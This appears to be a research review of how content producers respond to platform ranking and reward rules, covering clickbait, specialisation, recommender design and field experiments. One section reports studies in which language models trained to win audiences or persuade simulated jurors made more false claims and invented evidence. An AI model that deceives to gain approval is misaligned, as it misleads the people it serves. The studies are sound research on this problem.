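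The table also shows that making clickbait more expensive lowers the quality of what people watch, because producers spend money on clickbait that would otherwise go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this more generally for identical viewers, and suggest that platforms could therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which makes gaming them cheaper. But in the example, when clickbait becomes free, viewers get better videos with so much extra clickbait that they lose the little benefit they had.

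The model optimistically assumes that viewers can judge an item before they watch it. Much clickbait works because people can't judge it until after they click, so their benefit could be well below zero.

### Do clickbait and quality rise together on Twitter?

Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, as a proxy for clickbait, and a tweet's number of favorites as a proxy for quality.

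| | Personalised feed | Chronological feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tweets | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political tweets | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Other tweets | 0.048 | 0.004 |

The data fit the prediction but are weak evidence for it. The correlations are positive but weak, and the one for non-political tweets in the chronological feed could easily be due to chance. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that users may apply the anger scale differently, which would hide some of the relationship. A bigger problem is that a favorite is itself a form of engagement. If angry tweets attract more favorites, the correlation would be positive even if authors put no extra work into them.

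### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a similar problem with AI models as the producers. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each task started from a real product description, candidate biography or news article. A model wrote two drafts, and 20 people simulated by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning draft. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each draft.

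The models became more popular after training with text feedback, winning between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text 520 times out of 925 (56%). El and Zou also used GPT-4o to look for problems in the models' writing, and text feedback changed how often they occurred as follows.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
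| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading claims about products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| False claims in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist language in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were prompted to stay truthful. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for success "Moloch's bargain". In terms of the clickbait game, the simulated audience rewarded tempting claims it could not check, so nothing limited how much deception it would accept.

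Most of the increases are small. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise from text feedback. The rise in deceptive marketing is also fragile, because in two of three runs the detector found exactly the same rate before and after training. The largest headline figure, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, is much more solid, because it reflects an increase from 17 to about 49 false posts out of 1,024. With Llama, however, the same training reduced false posts.

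El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of by a biography. Popularity, misleading product claims and populist language all rose again. False claims in election messages didn't rise on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly rarer. El and Zou also point out that real people can check facts and may punish fabrication. Their test with real people covered only sales and measured only which text participants preferred.

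Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a stronger effect in a different setting. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them only for how far they moved the belief of a simulated juror who started out sceptical. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to spot. After 100 training steps, the models were far more persuasive, and invented claims had risen from about one per trial to more than six. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding only persuasion leads to deception, but it had no rival prosecutors, so it doesn't show that competition is necessary.

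*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied a simulated market run by competing AI agents that had not been trained to win. It analysed 2,583 emails and classed 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The rate fell over time, so competition did not make the agents steadily more dishonest.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, had AI agents choose memes to post for points. When the agents had to earn enough points to stay in the game, they chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often. But in tournaments, the less harmful agents finished higher. The tournament result probably depends on the simulation's rules, which gave harmful memes the highest starting points in 70% of cases but removed them 30% of the time. Agents kept choosing harmful memes even after a removal.

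Wei and colleagues also compared ways to prevent deception during training. Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Teaching them to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at spotting such claims but did not noticeably reduce their use of bad tactics. Subtracting points for each bad tactic cut their use by more than half, although the models became only about a quarter more persuasive than before training. This penalty worked better against coercive tactics than against false claims.

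## What if viewers want different things?

In the one-slot game, all viewers rank the videos in the same order, so producers compete only on quality. When tastes differ, a producer also has to decide which viewers to target, and may then face little competition for them.

### Quality as length, genre as direction

Jagadeesan and colleagues model a video as a vector whose length is its quality q and whose direction is its genre. With two attributes, comedy and drama, a video with 0.6 of comedy and 0.8 of drama has a quality of 1. A viewer's benefit is the dot product of the video's vector and the viewer's own, found by multiplying the numbers for each attribute and adding the results. A pure comedy fan, (1, 0), gets 0.6 from this video, and a pure drama fan, (0, 1), gets 0.8. A video costs q^β to make whatever its genre, and producers compete for each viewer in a separate winner-take-all contest.

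Suppose there are equally many comedy fans and drama fans, and winning either group is worth 1. At β = 2, a video costs comedy² + drama², so adding drama costs the same however much comedy the video already has. When β is below 2, adding drama costs less if the video already has comedy, so all producers make the same mixture. When β is above 2, it costs more, and producers specialise.

For example, let β = 4 and suppose every producer makes an equal mixture of comedy and drama. A mixture of quality 0.5 costs 0.0625 and earns 0.0625 on average, as the equal-profit condition requires. A pure comedy video of the same quality is worth as much to comedy fans as a mixture of quality 0.707. It loses the drama fans but wins the comedy fans with probability 0.125, so on average it earns twice what it costs. At β = 2, switching to pure comedy would break even.

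For any two equal groups whose tastes point in directions θ apart, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that producers specialise when β is above

β* = 2/(1 - cos θ).

The formula comes from checking small changes of genre. If a producer turns away from the halfway genre by an angle φ, the expected audience is proportional to

cos^β(θ/2 - φ) + cos^β(θ/2 + φ).

Staying at φ = 0 is best only if cos^β curves downwards at θ/2, which requires β sin²(θ/2) ≤ 1, or equivalently β ≤ β*.

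When the two groups' tastes are 90 degrees apart, the threshold is 2. At 60 degrees it is 4, so producers specialise only if doubling a video's quality multiplies its cost by more than 16. The threshold is higher because the halfway genre is only 30 degrees from each group and gives both 87% of the benefit of a perfectly matched video. At 30 degrees, the threshold is about 15.

The threshold depends on how a video's attributes combine to determine its cost, but not on the number of producers. If a video cost only as much as its strongest attribute, producers would never specialise, because anyone making a strong comedy could make its drama equally strong at no extra cost.

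Above the threshold, each producer picks at random from infinitely many blends of comedy and drama, because nobody knows what the others will make. They split into two distinct genres only in the limit of infinitely many producers, and those genres match the two groups' tastes exactly only if the tastes are at right angles.

### Why specialists keep a profit

Jagadeesan and colleagues solve the case of two producers and two groups of viewers whose tastes are at right angles. For β of at least 2, both producers always choose the same quality, (2/β)^(1/β), and randomise only over genre. Each earns 1 on average and spends 2/β, for an average profit of 1 - 2/β.

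At β = 4, each producer spends 0.5 and keeps 0.5. Making the video 1% better raises the expected audience by 2% and the cost by 4%. Because the cost is half the value of the audience, the two changes roughly cancel, and neither producer gains by spending more. In the one-genre contest, a slightly better video takes all the viewers from a close rival. Here the rival's video is usually in a different genre, so a small improvement wins over few of its fans.

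Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether viewers gain from specialisation. We can answer this for our example by using their formulas to compare it with a market where everyone has to make the halfway genre.

| β = 4 | Each viewer's benefit | Total spending | Profit each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two producers, halfway genre only | 0.747 | 2 | 0 |
| Two producers, any genre | 0.673 | 1 | 0.5 |
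| Very many producers, halfway genre only | 0.673 | 2 | 0 |
| Very many producers, any genre | 0.800 | 2 | 0 |

With two producers, specialisation makes viewers worse off, because spending falls by half and the better match to their tastes doesn't make up for it. The same is true for any β between 2 and about 20. With very many producers, each genre has enough rivals to keep competition strong, and viewers gain 19%. This reverses the one-genre result, where extra producers slightly lowered the quality shown.

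### What film ratings suggest

Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold for real tastes, using MovieLens-100K, a dataset of 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard algorithm, to turn the ratings into a taste vector of 2 to 40 numbers for each person.

The estimated threshold fell as the vectors got longer, because longer vectors record more differences between viewers. A platform could therefore encourage specialisation by describing its viewers in more detail. Below the threshold, the genre that all producers make favours whichever attributes are cheap to produce, and it generally differs from the average taste.

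The analysis takes viewers' tastes from ratings, but it has no data on producers and assumes their cost function, so we can't tell from the results whether film-makers are above or below the threshold. The direct estimates also relied on only a few dozen randomly chosen viewers at a time and on random sampling to find profitable blends. If the sampling missed some, the true threshold is lower.

### When producers choose only the genre

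Many platforms don't always show the best match. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies a platform that uses a softmax, so the chance of showing an item is proportional to e^(match/τ), where τ (tau) is the temperature. At a low temperature the platform nearly always picks the best match, and at a high one it picks almost at random. Every item has the same quality and costs nothing to produce, so producers choose only a direction, and they want as many views as possible.

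This game always has a mixed equilibrium, but it may not have one in which each producer settles on a single genre. At high temperatures, all producers do well by making content for the average viewer. With n producers, an item's chance of being shown is then roughly

1/n + (match - average match)/(nτ),

which rises in a straight line with the match. Adding this up over all viewers leaves only the match with the average viewer.

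Suppose 60% of viewers like only comedy, 40% like only drama, and ten producers all make the same mix of the two, matched to the average viewer's taste. If one producer switches to pure comedy, its share of views falls from 10% to 9.4% when τ = 1, but rises to 22% when τ = 0.1.

Platforms often add randomness to their recommendations to learn about new items. In this model, that randomness hurts niche producers, because they depend on the algorithm to find their few fans.

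Hron and colleagues suggest that platforms simulate such effects before they change an algorithm. They ran simulations with taste vectors from MovieLens and from the music service LastFM, and at τ = 1 the simulated producers all converged on the same content. With MovieLens, longer taste vectors also led producers to favour men's tastes more. The simulation finds only strategies that producers could not improve with a small change, and it assumes that producers know exactly how the algorithm will represent their work.

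*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) studies producers who are rewarded for engagement, defined as the probability that a viewer is shown their content multiplied by how well the content matches that viewer's tastes. Each producer divides a fixed amount of effort among content attributes. The paper proves that in equilibrium each producer puts all of that effort into one attribute.

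Suppose half the viewers want only cooking and half want only travel, and the platform shows each video in proportion to its match with the viewer. For each viewer, the rivals' matches add up to 1. A pure cooking video has a match of 1 with cooking fans and reaches half of them, so it earns an average of 0.25 per viewer across both groups. A half-and-half video has a match of 0.5 with everyone and reaches a third of them, so it earns only 0.167. For a cooking fan, halving the match lowers both the chance of being shown the video and the engagement if it is shown.

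Under the same proportional rule, if every viewer cares about only one subject, producers split across subjects roughly in proportion to audience size. If there are ten producers and three subjects that attract 60%, 30% and 10% of viewers, six producers serve the largest audience, three the next and one the smallest.

In simulations with MovieLens tastes and softmax recommendations, Acharya and colleagues found that producers specialised more at lower temperatures, and that both producers and viewers did better. The evidence is weakest at the lowest temperatures. The proof for softmax requires a large market, and at a temperature of τ = 0.1 its condition is guaranteed to hold only with about 22,000 producers or more. The simulations had at most 100 producers and considered only single-attribute strategies, so they couldn't show whether a producer would have done better with a mixture of attributes.

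### How much do viewers lose to competition?

A platform that shows several items gives viewers some choice. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that shows the K best matches and pays producers for engagement. Viewers pick their favourite from the list, based on the match and a random element such as their mood. The table gives an upper limit on how much of the best possible total benefit viewers can lose because producers pursue their own interests.

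| Items shown | Nearly predictable viewers | Less predictable viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 47% | 39% |
| 5 | 46% | 34% |
| 7 | 44% | 31% |

The possible loss shrinks only slowly, roughly as 1/log K. In simulations with MovieLens tastes and five items shown, the actual loss was much smaller. When producers learned at the best rate, viewers lost 9% of the possible benefit with five producers and 2% with 100.

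The guarantee fails if producers earn money for views instead of engagement. Suppose 100 casual viewers each get a benefit of 0.01 from any light video, and ten fans each get a benefit of 1 from a specialist video. There are two producers, and only one can make the specialist video. That producer would get 55 views, half the total, from a light video and ten from the specialist one. If it is paid by views, it makes the light video, and viewers get a total benefit of 1 instead of 11. Payment by engagement would lead it to make the specialist video, which would earn it 10 instead of about 0.5.

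All these limits compare different choices of content and leave out the cost of producing that content. They measure the harm from poor variety but not from underinvestment in quality.

### When rewarding merit lowers welfare

Engagement pay can still leave minorities without content. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) prove this for every reward rule that meets two conditions. The rule must reward merit, meaning that a better match never earns less than a worse one, an irrelevant item earns nothing, and one producer's improvement never raises another's reward. The total payout must also never fall when an item gets better.

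In one version of their example, ten producers compete for twenty viewers. Eleven viewers want football, and the other nine each want a different subject, such as gardening. Videos cost nothing to make, and each covers one subject perfectly. If all ten producers make football videos and share the audience, each gets 1.1 viewers on average. A producer who switches to gardening gets only one viewer, so all ten stay with football and the other nine viewers get no videos they want.

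In a large market of this kind, viewers lose at least 1/(K+1) of the possible benefit when the platform shows K items. They lose at least half with one item and at least a sixth with five.

Yao and colleagues propose giving up the second property. The simplest version of their rule pays the winner its margin over the runner-up. Ten equally good football videos then earn nothing, and a lone gardening video earns 1, so producers spread out until every viewer has something to watch. More generally, the rule can pay each producer what viewers would lose if its item disappeared. Any gain a producer makes by changing its content then raises total welfare, net of production costs, by the same amount. A best outcome is therefore always an equilibrium, though in general producers could also get stuck at a worse one.

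Exposure alone can't implement the margin rule, so the platform needs to pay cash. Improving one video never reduces total views, so any exposure rule that rewards merit also has the second property.

The margin rule also does well in the one-slot game. Suppose there are five producers, β = 2, and the platform pays the winner 1.414 per unit of its margin. In one equilibrium, a single producer makes a video of quality 0.707, collects 1 and spends 0.5, while the others make nothing. Viewers get almost the same quality as under winner-take-all (0.714), and producers spend half as much in total. But the platform must measure quality on an absolute scale, and average quality across the five producers falls to 0.141.

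In simulations with ten producers, Yao and colleagues found that their rules generally gave higher welfare than paying for exposure or engagement, mostly because they served minority tastes better. The advantage was smaller when it was harder for producers to leave their usual subject.

The football result depends on videos being free to make. If quality were costly and the best football video won all eleven viewers, competition among ten producers would use up the whole prize and leave them no profit. Any of them could earn almost 1 by making a very cheap gardening video instead. Costly competition would therefore push producers into niches even if the reward rule stayed the same, although niche viewers might get poor videos.

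### Learning tastes when producers respond

A platform has to estimate tastes from noisy ratings. Most systems use regularisation, which shrinks the estimates towards zero. This makes them less sensitive to noise but biases them towards mainstream content.

Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, ask how much regularisation is best when producers adapt. In their model, the platform estimates a viewer's taste for a subject with N items by multiplying the viewer's average rating for it by N/(N+λ), where λ is the strength of regularisation. Suppose a viewer's true tastes are 0.8 for mainstream content and 0.6 for niche content, and the platform has nine mainstream items and one niche item. With λ = 1 and accurate ratings, the estimates are 0.72 and 0.30.

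If the catalogue is fixed, this error does no harm. The viewer should get a mainstream video anyway, and the wider gap between the estimates makes noise less likely to change that choice. But if producers can adapt, they make videos that match the estimate instead of the viewer's actual taste. The viewer then gets a video with too little niche content and loses about 3% of the possible benefit.

Wang and colleagues show that for viewers who prefer mainstream content, competition makes weaker regularisation better once the catalogue is large enough. For viewers with niche tastes, weak regularisation is a good choice with or without competition. In simulations with MovieLens tastes and ten producers, the best regularisation strength, λ, fell from 0.8 with a fixed catalogue to between 0.2 and 0.4 with adapting producers. The result held in most of their additional tests, but in two the best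 λ was the same for fixed catalogues and adapting producers. The simulated producers could change subject without penalty and always had access to the platform's estimate of each viewer's tastes, which makes them more responsive than real producers.

### Which exposure-policy results carry over?

Below the specialisation threshold, the results from the one-slot game carry over. The threshold is the same for every exposure policy that doesn't treat all ranks the same. Under any such policy, the equal-profit condition in the halfway-genre equilibrium means that the exposure gained from higher quality exactly covers its cost. The gain from turning towards one group therefore depends only on β and the angle θ. For example, if two groups' tastes are 60 degrees apart and β = 2, producers all make the same genre under winner-take-all, all-but-last and any policy in between. Winner-take-all then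 gives viewers the best content, and all-but-last gives the highest average quality.

Above the threshold, total spending no longer has to equal the value of the slots, as the example with two producers showed. Winner-take-all also becomes somewhat less effective, because it relies on competition between producers. A producer who is sure to be alone in a genre wins its fans with almost no effort, but a minimum quality for exposure would still motivate that producer to invest.

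All-but-last hurts viewers more when they want different genres, because it can show them the wrong genre as well as a lower-quality video. Suppose three producers make comedy and two make drama. All-but-last would show comedy fans a drama a quarter of the time and drama fans a comedy half the time.

These comparisons don't show which policy is best above the threshold, because Jagadeesan and colleagues keep winner-take-all fixed and Golrezaei and colleagues assume that all viewers want the same thing.

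## Do real producers respond to prizes as the models predict?

The models predict how producers respond when a platform divides a fixed prize differently, so a direct test would change the division and measure the quality of the resulting items. Laboratory experiments can control the prizes exactly, but their contestants are mostly students who play for an hour or two. Field experiments on video platforms involve real producers, but they mostly measure the number of uploads, and rarely their quality.

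### Overspending and drop-outs in the laboratory

In a typical laboratory all-pay contest, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to spend on competing. The baseline game predicts that equal players together spend what the prize is worth, but laboratory players often spend more and lose money on average. Some may enjoy winning itself, since people sometimes pay to compete for a prize worth nothing, and others may misjudge their chances. Overspending is less common in tournaments where luck also affects the ranking. If video makers overspend too, a platform gets more quality from a given prize than the models predict, and producers lose money on average.

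Drop-outs are harder to interpret, because equally able players who sit out may be following one of the lopsided equilibria of winner-take-all.

That explanation doesn't work when abilities are private, as in Moldovanu and Sela's model, because effort should then rise smoothly with ability. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested the theory of how to divide prizes. Total effort was close to the prediction, but low-ability players made little or no effort and high-ability players made more than predicted.

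This matters for a platform because viewers see only the best item. In Moldovanu and Sela's example with three producers, linear costs and a single prize, suppose the less able half of producers make nothing and the more able half make items 12% better than the formulas predict. Average quality across producers stays at 0.455, but the average quality of the item shown rises from 0.85 to 0.93. This rise occurs even though one time in eight all three producers come from the less able half and nobody makes anything. An experiment that reported only the average across producers would show no departure from the theory.

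Drop-outs are also the usual reason given for offering several prizes. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* cites work by Freeman and Gelber (2010) as evidence that several prizes can motivate people more than one large prize that many have little chance of winning. The theory supports several prizes if the goal is average effort and costs are convex, but not if the goal is the quality of the content shown.

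### Do contestants gamble when only the winner gets paid?

The theory predicts that producers who can choose how much risk to take will gamble most under winner-take-all and least under all-but-last. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Winning ways* with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a lottery by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50, with an average score of at most 9. A cautious student could put every marker on 9, while a bold one could put 75 on 0 and 25 on 36. A computer then drew a score from each lottery, ranked the group by score and handed out the prizes.

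Each student played 20 rounds under one set of prizes, always in the same group, and received the prize from one randomly chosen round. Five of the seven treatments had groups of four and the same total prize. The table gives the standard deviation and skewness of the lotteries. Skewness is positive when most scores are low and a few are very high.

| Prizes, from worst rank to best | Standard deviation: predicted, observed | Skewness: predicted, observed |
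| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 10, 370 (winner-take-all) | 10.2, 9.2 | 1.06, 0.40 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5, 5.9 | 0.64, -0.14 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2, 5.4 | 0, -0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1, 4.1 | -0.58, -0.74 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 (all-but-last) | 3.4, 3.8 | -1.06, -0.97 |

Both observed columns follow the predicted order from top to bottom, although the second and third rows are too close to tell apart, as are the last two. The students took about the right amount of risk when the prizes were fairly equal and too little when they were very unequal. Even after practice, in the last ten rounds, the skewness under winner-take-all was still only about 0.4.

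Risk aversion can't explain the caution under winner-take-all. With only two possible prizes, even a very cautious person should pick the lottery with the best chance of winning. The students may have disliked scoring zero, or may not have worked out what score they needed to beat three rivals.

The standard deviation also rose, as predicted, when a winner-take-all contest grew from two players to four. It went from 6.2 to 9.2, compared with a predicted rise from 5.2 to 10.2. But merging three two-player contests into one with six players and three winners had no clear effect on the standard deviation (6.2 before, 6.0 after), although the theory predicts a rise from 5.2 to 6.8. The students seem to have reacted to the number of rivals per prize and not to the size of the contest, which casts some doubt on detailed predictions about how a platform should group its producers.

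If the students had followed the theory exactly, a platform that used these prizes as its exposure policy would have shown viewers an average score of 20.6 under winner-take-all and 10.3 under all-but-last. The students chose less risky lotteries under winner-take-all than the theory predicts, so its actual advantage is probably somewhat smaller. The experiment fixes the average score at 9, so it can't test the prediction that average quality is the same under every policy once producers can gamble. Testing that would require letting the students choose their effort as well.

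### Removing some stars from the feed

The closest thing to a test of the discouragement effect on a large video app is an experiment that changed which rivals people saw. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes the experiment, which ran on an app that shows one full-screen video at a time, much like the one-slot game. The app had more than 380 million daily users in 2023 and doesn't pay them for uploading.

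In January 2021, the app picked a random 15% of its most-followed 0.3% of creators and hid their videos from a random tenth of its users for eight days. Another tenth of users saw the normal feed. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the two groups who had both watched and uploaded a video in the previous month. Such users supply about 90% of the app's videos.

| Change among users who didn't see the hidden creators | Effect |
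| --- | --- |
| Average popularity of the creators they saw | -25.6% |
| Time spent watching | -1.34% |
| Videos uploaded | +2.71% |
| Likes, comments and shares per uploaded video | No significant change |

The fall in watch time suggests that popular creators' videos are better, or at least better liked. The rise in uploads fits the discouragement effect, since people who see fewer popular creators may think they have a decent chance themselves. Zeng and colleagues also propose that people who watch less have more time to film, but they can't separate the two explanations.

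The experiment didn't change anyone's prize, however. The app ranked both groups' uploads with the same recommender, so if the first explanation is right, people posted more because they misjudged the competition. Their follower counts did not rise afterwards. In the models, producers know how strong their competition is, and a platform that made the stars less visible to everyone would change producers' actual chances of winning as well as their impression of those chances. The stars might then invest less, but the experiment compares people who saw different feeds, so it can't show how the hidden creators reacted.

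The quality result is the most interesting one for the models. The app tracked each video's likes, comments and shares for two years after upload, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall in likes of more than about 0.01 standard deviations. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their change to the feed affected how many videos people made but not how good they were. They warn that this isn't a clean estimate, because the change also affected who posted, so the two groups' videos come from slightly different sets of people. Likes also depend on how many viewers the app sends to a video, so they measure exposure as well as quality.

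Zeng and colleagues then estimated a model in which each user divides time between watching, uploading and everything else. Uploading becomes less attractive as the creators in the feed become more popular relative to the user. The model implies that the app should have shown several groups of users less popular creators than it did. This result depends on how much an extra upload is worth to the app compared with an extra minute of watching, and it assumes that all uploads are equally valuable.

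### Does more exposure bring more videos, or better ones?

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of the same trade-off in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*. In their model, each creator's subject and quality are fixed, and the creator chooses only how many items to make. A viewer is more likely to see a creator's work if there are more items or if they better match the viewer's taste. The number of items matters less when the platform matches items to tastes more precisely.

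Suppose two creators compete for a viewer who gets a benefit of 1 from the first creator's items and 0.5 from the second's, and making x items costs x². In equilibrium, both creators make the same number of items, and their total is the square root of 2P(1-P), where P is the chance that the viewer sees an item from the first creator.

| Chance of seeing the better match | Viewer's average benefit | Total items made |
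| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (random) | 0.750 | 0.707 |
| 75% | 0.875 | 0.612 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.424 |
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.141 |

Both creators give up for the same reason unequal producers do under winner-take-all. When the better match is almost sure to win, extra work by either creator is unlikely to change the outcome. Yao and colleagues prove that, when there is one type of viewer and some creators match it better than others, greater precision always raises viewers' benefit but, beyond some point, always lowers output. They found the same trade-off with many types of viewer in simulations of 1,000 viewers and 200 creators, some of which used film ratings.

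They also searched for the best amount of randomness, which raised the platform's score by more than 20% compared with almost exact matching. But that score is viewers' benefit plus half the total number of items, and viewers in the model gain nothing from a larger catalogue. Anyone who thinks an extra upload is worth little will want less randomness than the simulations suggest. The more robust advice is to add randomness mainly for viewers who like many different creators, since they lose least from an imperfect match.

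Yao and colleagues, four of whom are from Meta, briefly describe how creators behave on Instagram, which Meta owns. When the recommender sends more traffic to a group of creators, more of them post and they post more often. Sending more traffic to popular creators often reduces activity among less prominent ones. Across the platform, creators with more views tend to produce more. Yao and colleagues give no figures because a non-disclosure agreement covers the details. The correlation between views and output is weak evidence by itself, since active creators collect more views, but the response to extra traffic is closer to what the models describe.

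A 2024 study by Hu and co-authors reportedly found that creators on a large video platform made significantly more videos when it boosted their exposure, without a loss of quality. Whether the exposure models predict this depends on the kind of boost. If a boost doubles the audience for whatever a creator makes, it acts like a more valuable slot, which raises quality in the one-slot game. If it adds a fixed number of views regardless of quality, the creator has no extra reason to improve the video. This result lies between the two cases. A boost for some creators also takes views from others, so the gain for one group overstates what a platform would get by changing its policy for everyone.

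The models assume that producers want exposure even when it doesn't bring in money. Srinivasan (2024) tested this on Reddit, where people post anonymously and have few ways to earn from an audience. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* finds that posting there still responds strongly to viewers' attention, which supports treating exposure as a prize. The finding doesn't tell us how the value of exposure changes as views increase, such as whether the second thousand views are worth as much to a poster as the first, and the choice between policies depends partly on that.

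### Paying people a few cents to post

The largest experiment on rewards for producers used cash. In *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 7.35 million people who had uploaded to a short-video platform on fewer than three days in the previous four weeks. For one week in August 2021, the platform offered four randomly chosen groups a small reward for posting at least one video, and made no offer to a fifth group.

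The rewards ranged from about 2 to 7 US cents. The last two columns of the table estimate the cost of each additional poster, assuming that everyone who posted collected the reward. Under that assumption, most of the money goes to people who would have posted anyway.

| Reward (US cents) | Increase in the share who posted | Average cost per additional poster | Cost per additional poster of raising the reward to this level |
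| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.78 | 13.0% | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| 3.58 | 16.2% | $0.26 | $0.67 |
| 5.38 | 18.3% | $0.35 | $1.05 |
| 7.18 | 19.7% | $0.44 | $1.60 |

Whether there was a reward mattered much more than its size. Offering four times the money increased the effect by only half. This is hard to explain if people simply compare the reward with the effort of filming, because very few people would find a video worth making for 2 cents but not for nothing. The offer may have worked partly as a reminder. The study has no group that saw the task without a reward, so it can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the money.

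People who had posted less than the median in the previous month responded less to the offer, while people who watched less responded more. Cash is therefore a weak way for a platform to motivate its least active posters.

In the models, this scheme is a cash payment to every producer regardless of rank, much like guaranteeing exposure to the last-ranked item. The one-slot game predicts that such a payment has no effect on quality. If uploading has a cost, the payment brings in more producers, which is what happened. Zhang and colleagues recorded only whether a person posted, so their data can't show whether the extra videos were worth watching. This was deliberate, because the platform wanted occasional posters to get into the habit and considered one video a week enough.

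The scheme also goes against Chen, Li and Preuss's advice to reward weaker creators only with exposure. But a platform that can't yet tell which newcomers are capable has a reason to pay all of them a little to find out.

### The prize rules platforms have used

Platforms' programmes mostly reward views rather than rank. Their terms change often, so each example describes the rule as it stood on a particular date.

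When Snapchat launched its Spotlight feed in November 2020, it shared more than $1 million a day among the creators of top videos, mainly according to each video's unique views that day. Paying in proportion to views raises the total reward for every rank by the same factor, so it makes each slot more valuable without changing how rewards are divided between the winner and the runners-up. The advertising share that YouTube pays on long videos works in the same way.

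Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, and the money that smaller tracks would have earned goes to the rest. In the one-slot game, moving reward from the bottom rank to the top raises quality, but Spotify's rule probably has a tiny effect on a musician because 1,000 streams bring in only a few dollars. The rule matters more for bulk uploaders. Someone with 10,000 tracks that each got 100 streams in a year would once have earned royalties on a million streams and now earns nothing. The rule sets a minimum standard rather than a prize for rank, and it works against mass uploads of low-effort content because uploaders can't combine small audiences to qualify.

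When TikTok's Creator Rewards Program began in 2024, it paid for views of videos longer than a minute and admitted only accounts with at least 10,000 followers. Late in 2024, X switched to paying creators for engagement from its paying subscribers. Both programs pay for audience response but limit which creators, videos or viewers count. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* compares the mix of exposure and cash in its model with the recommendations and payments on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok's follower minimum fits the model, which gives cash only to the ablest creators. But in the model, stars get cash in place of additional exposure, whereas pay per view gives the most cash to creators who already get the most exposure.

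### Has anyone tested an exposure policy?

None of these studies changed how exposure depends on rank and then measured the quality of what producers made. *Winning ways* changed the rank prizes but held average performance fixed. The two experiments on video platforms changed what people saw or paid them to post. The Twitter survey on clickbait and the MovieLens analysis of tastes didn't change producers' incentives. Hakimov's *Contests at the workplace with and without prize selection* ran all-pay contests with two and with four prizes among 302 workers at a Russian microcredit company, but the prizes were money rather than exposure.

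The evidence supports some predictions much better than others. People take more risks when prizes are more unequal, as predicted, though less than they should when one winner takes everything. They also make more when they get more attention. The predictions that matter most for choosing a policy, that total spending stays the same and that all-but-last prizes raise average quality but lower the quality shown, haven't been tested in the field.

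A test wouldn't need many producers. If the base example is right and the platform can measure quality exactly, about 15 groups of five producers under each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in average quality between winner-take-all and all-but-last.

Designing the experiment would be harder than recruiting for it. An exposure policy works through competition, so a platform can't put individual producers under different policies. It would have to assign whole groups that don't compete with each other. It would also need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on exposure. It could get one by showing every item, including those the policy gives little or no exposure, to the same number of randomly chosen viewers, as in Ghosh and McAfee's rule for testing new items. Producers would need weeks to learn how the new policy treats them. Throughout those weeks, the platform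 would have to keep using all-but-last in the groups assigned to it, and the producers there would have to believe that it would.
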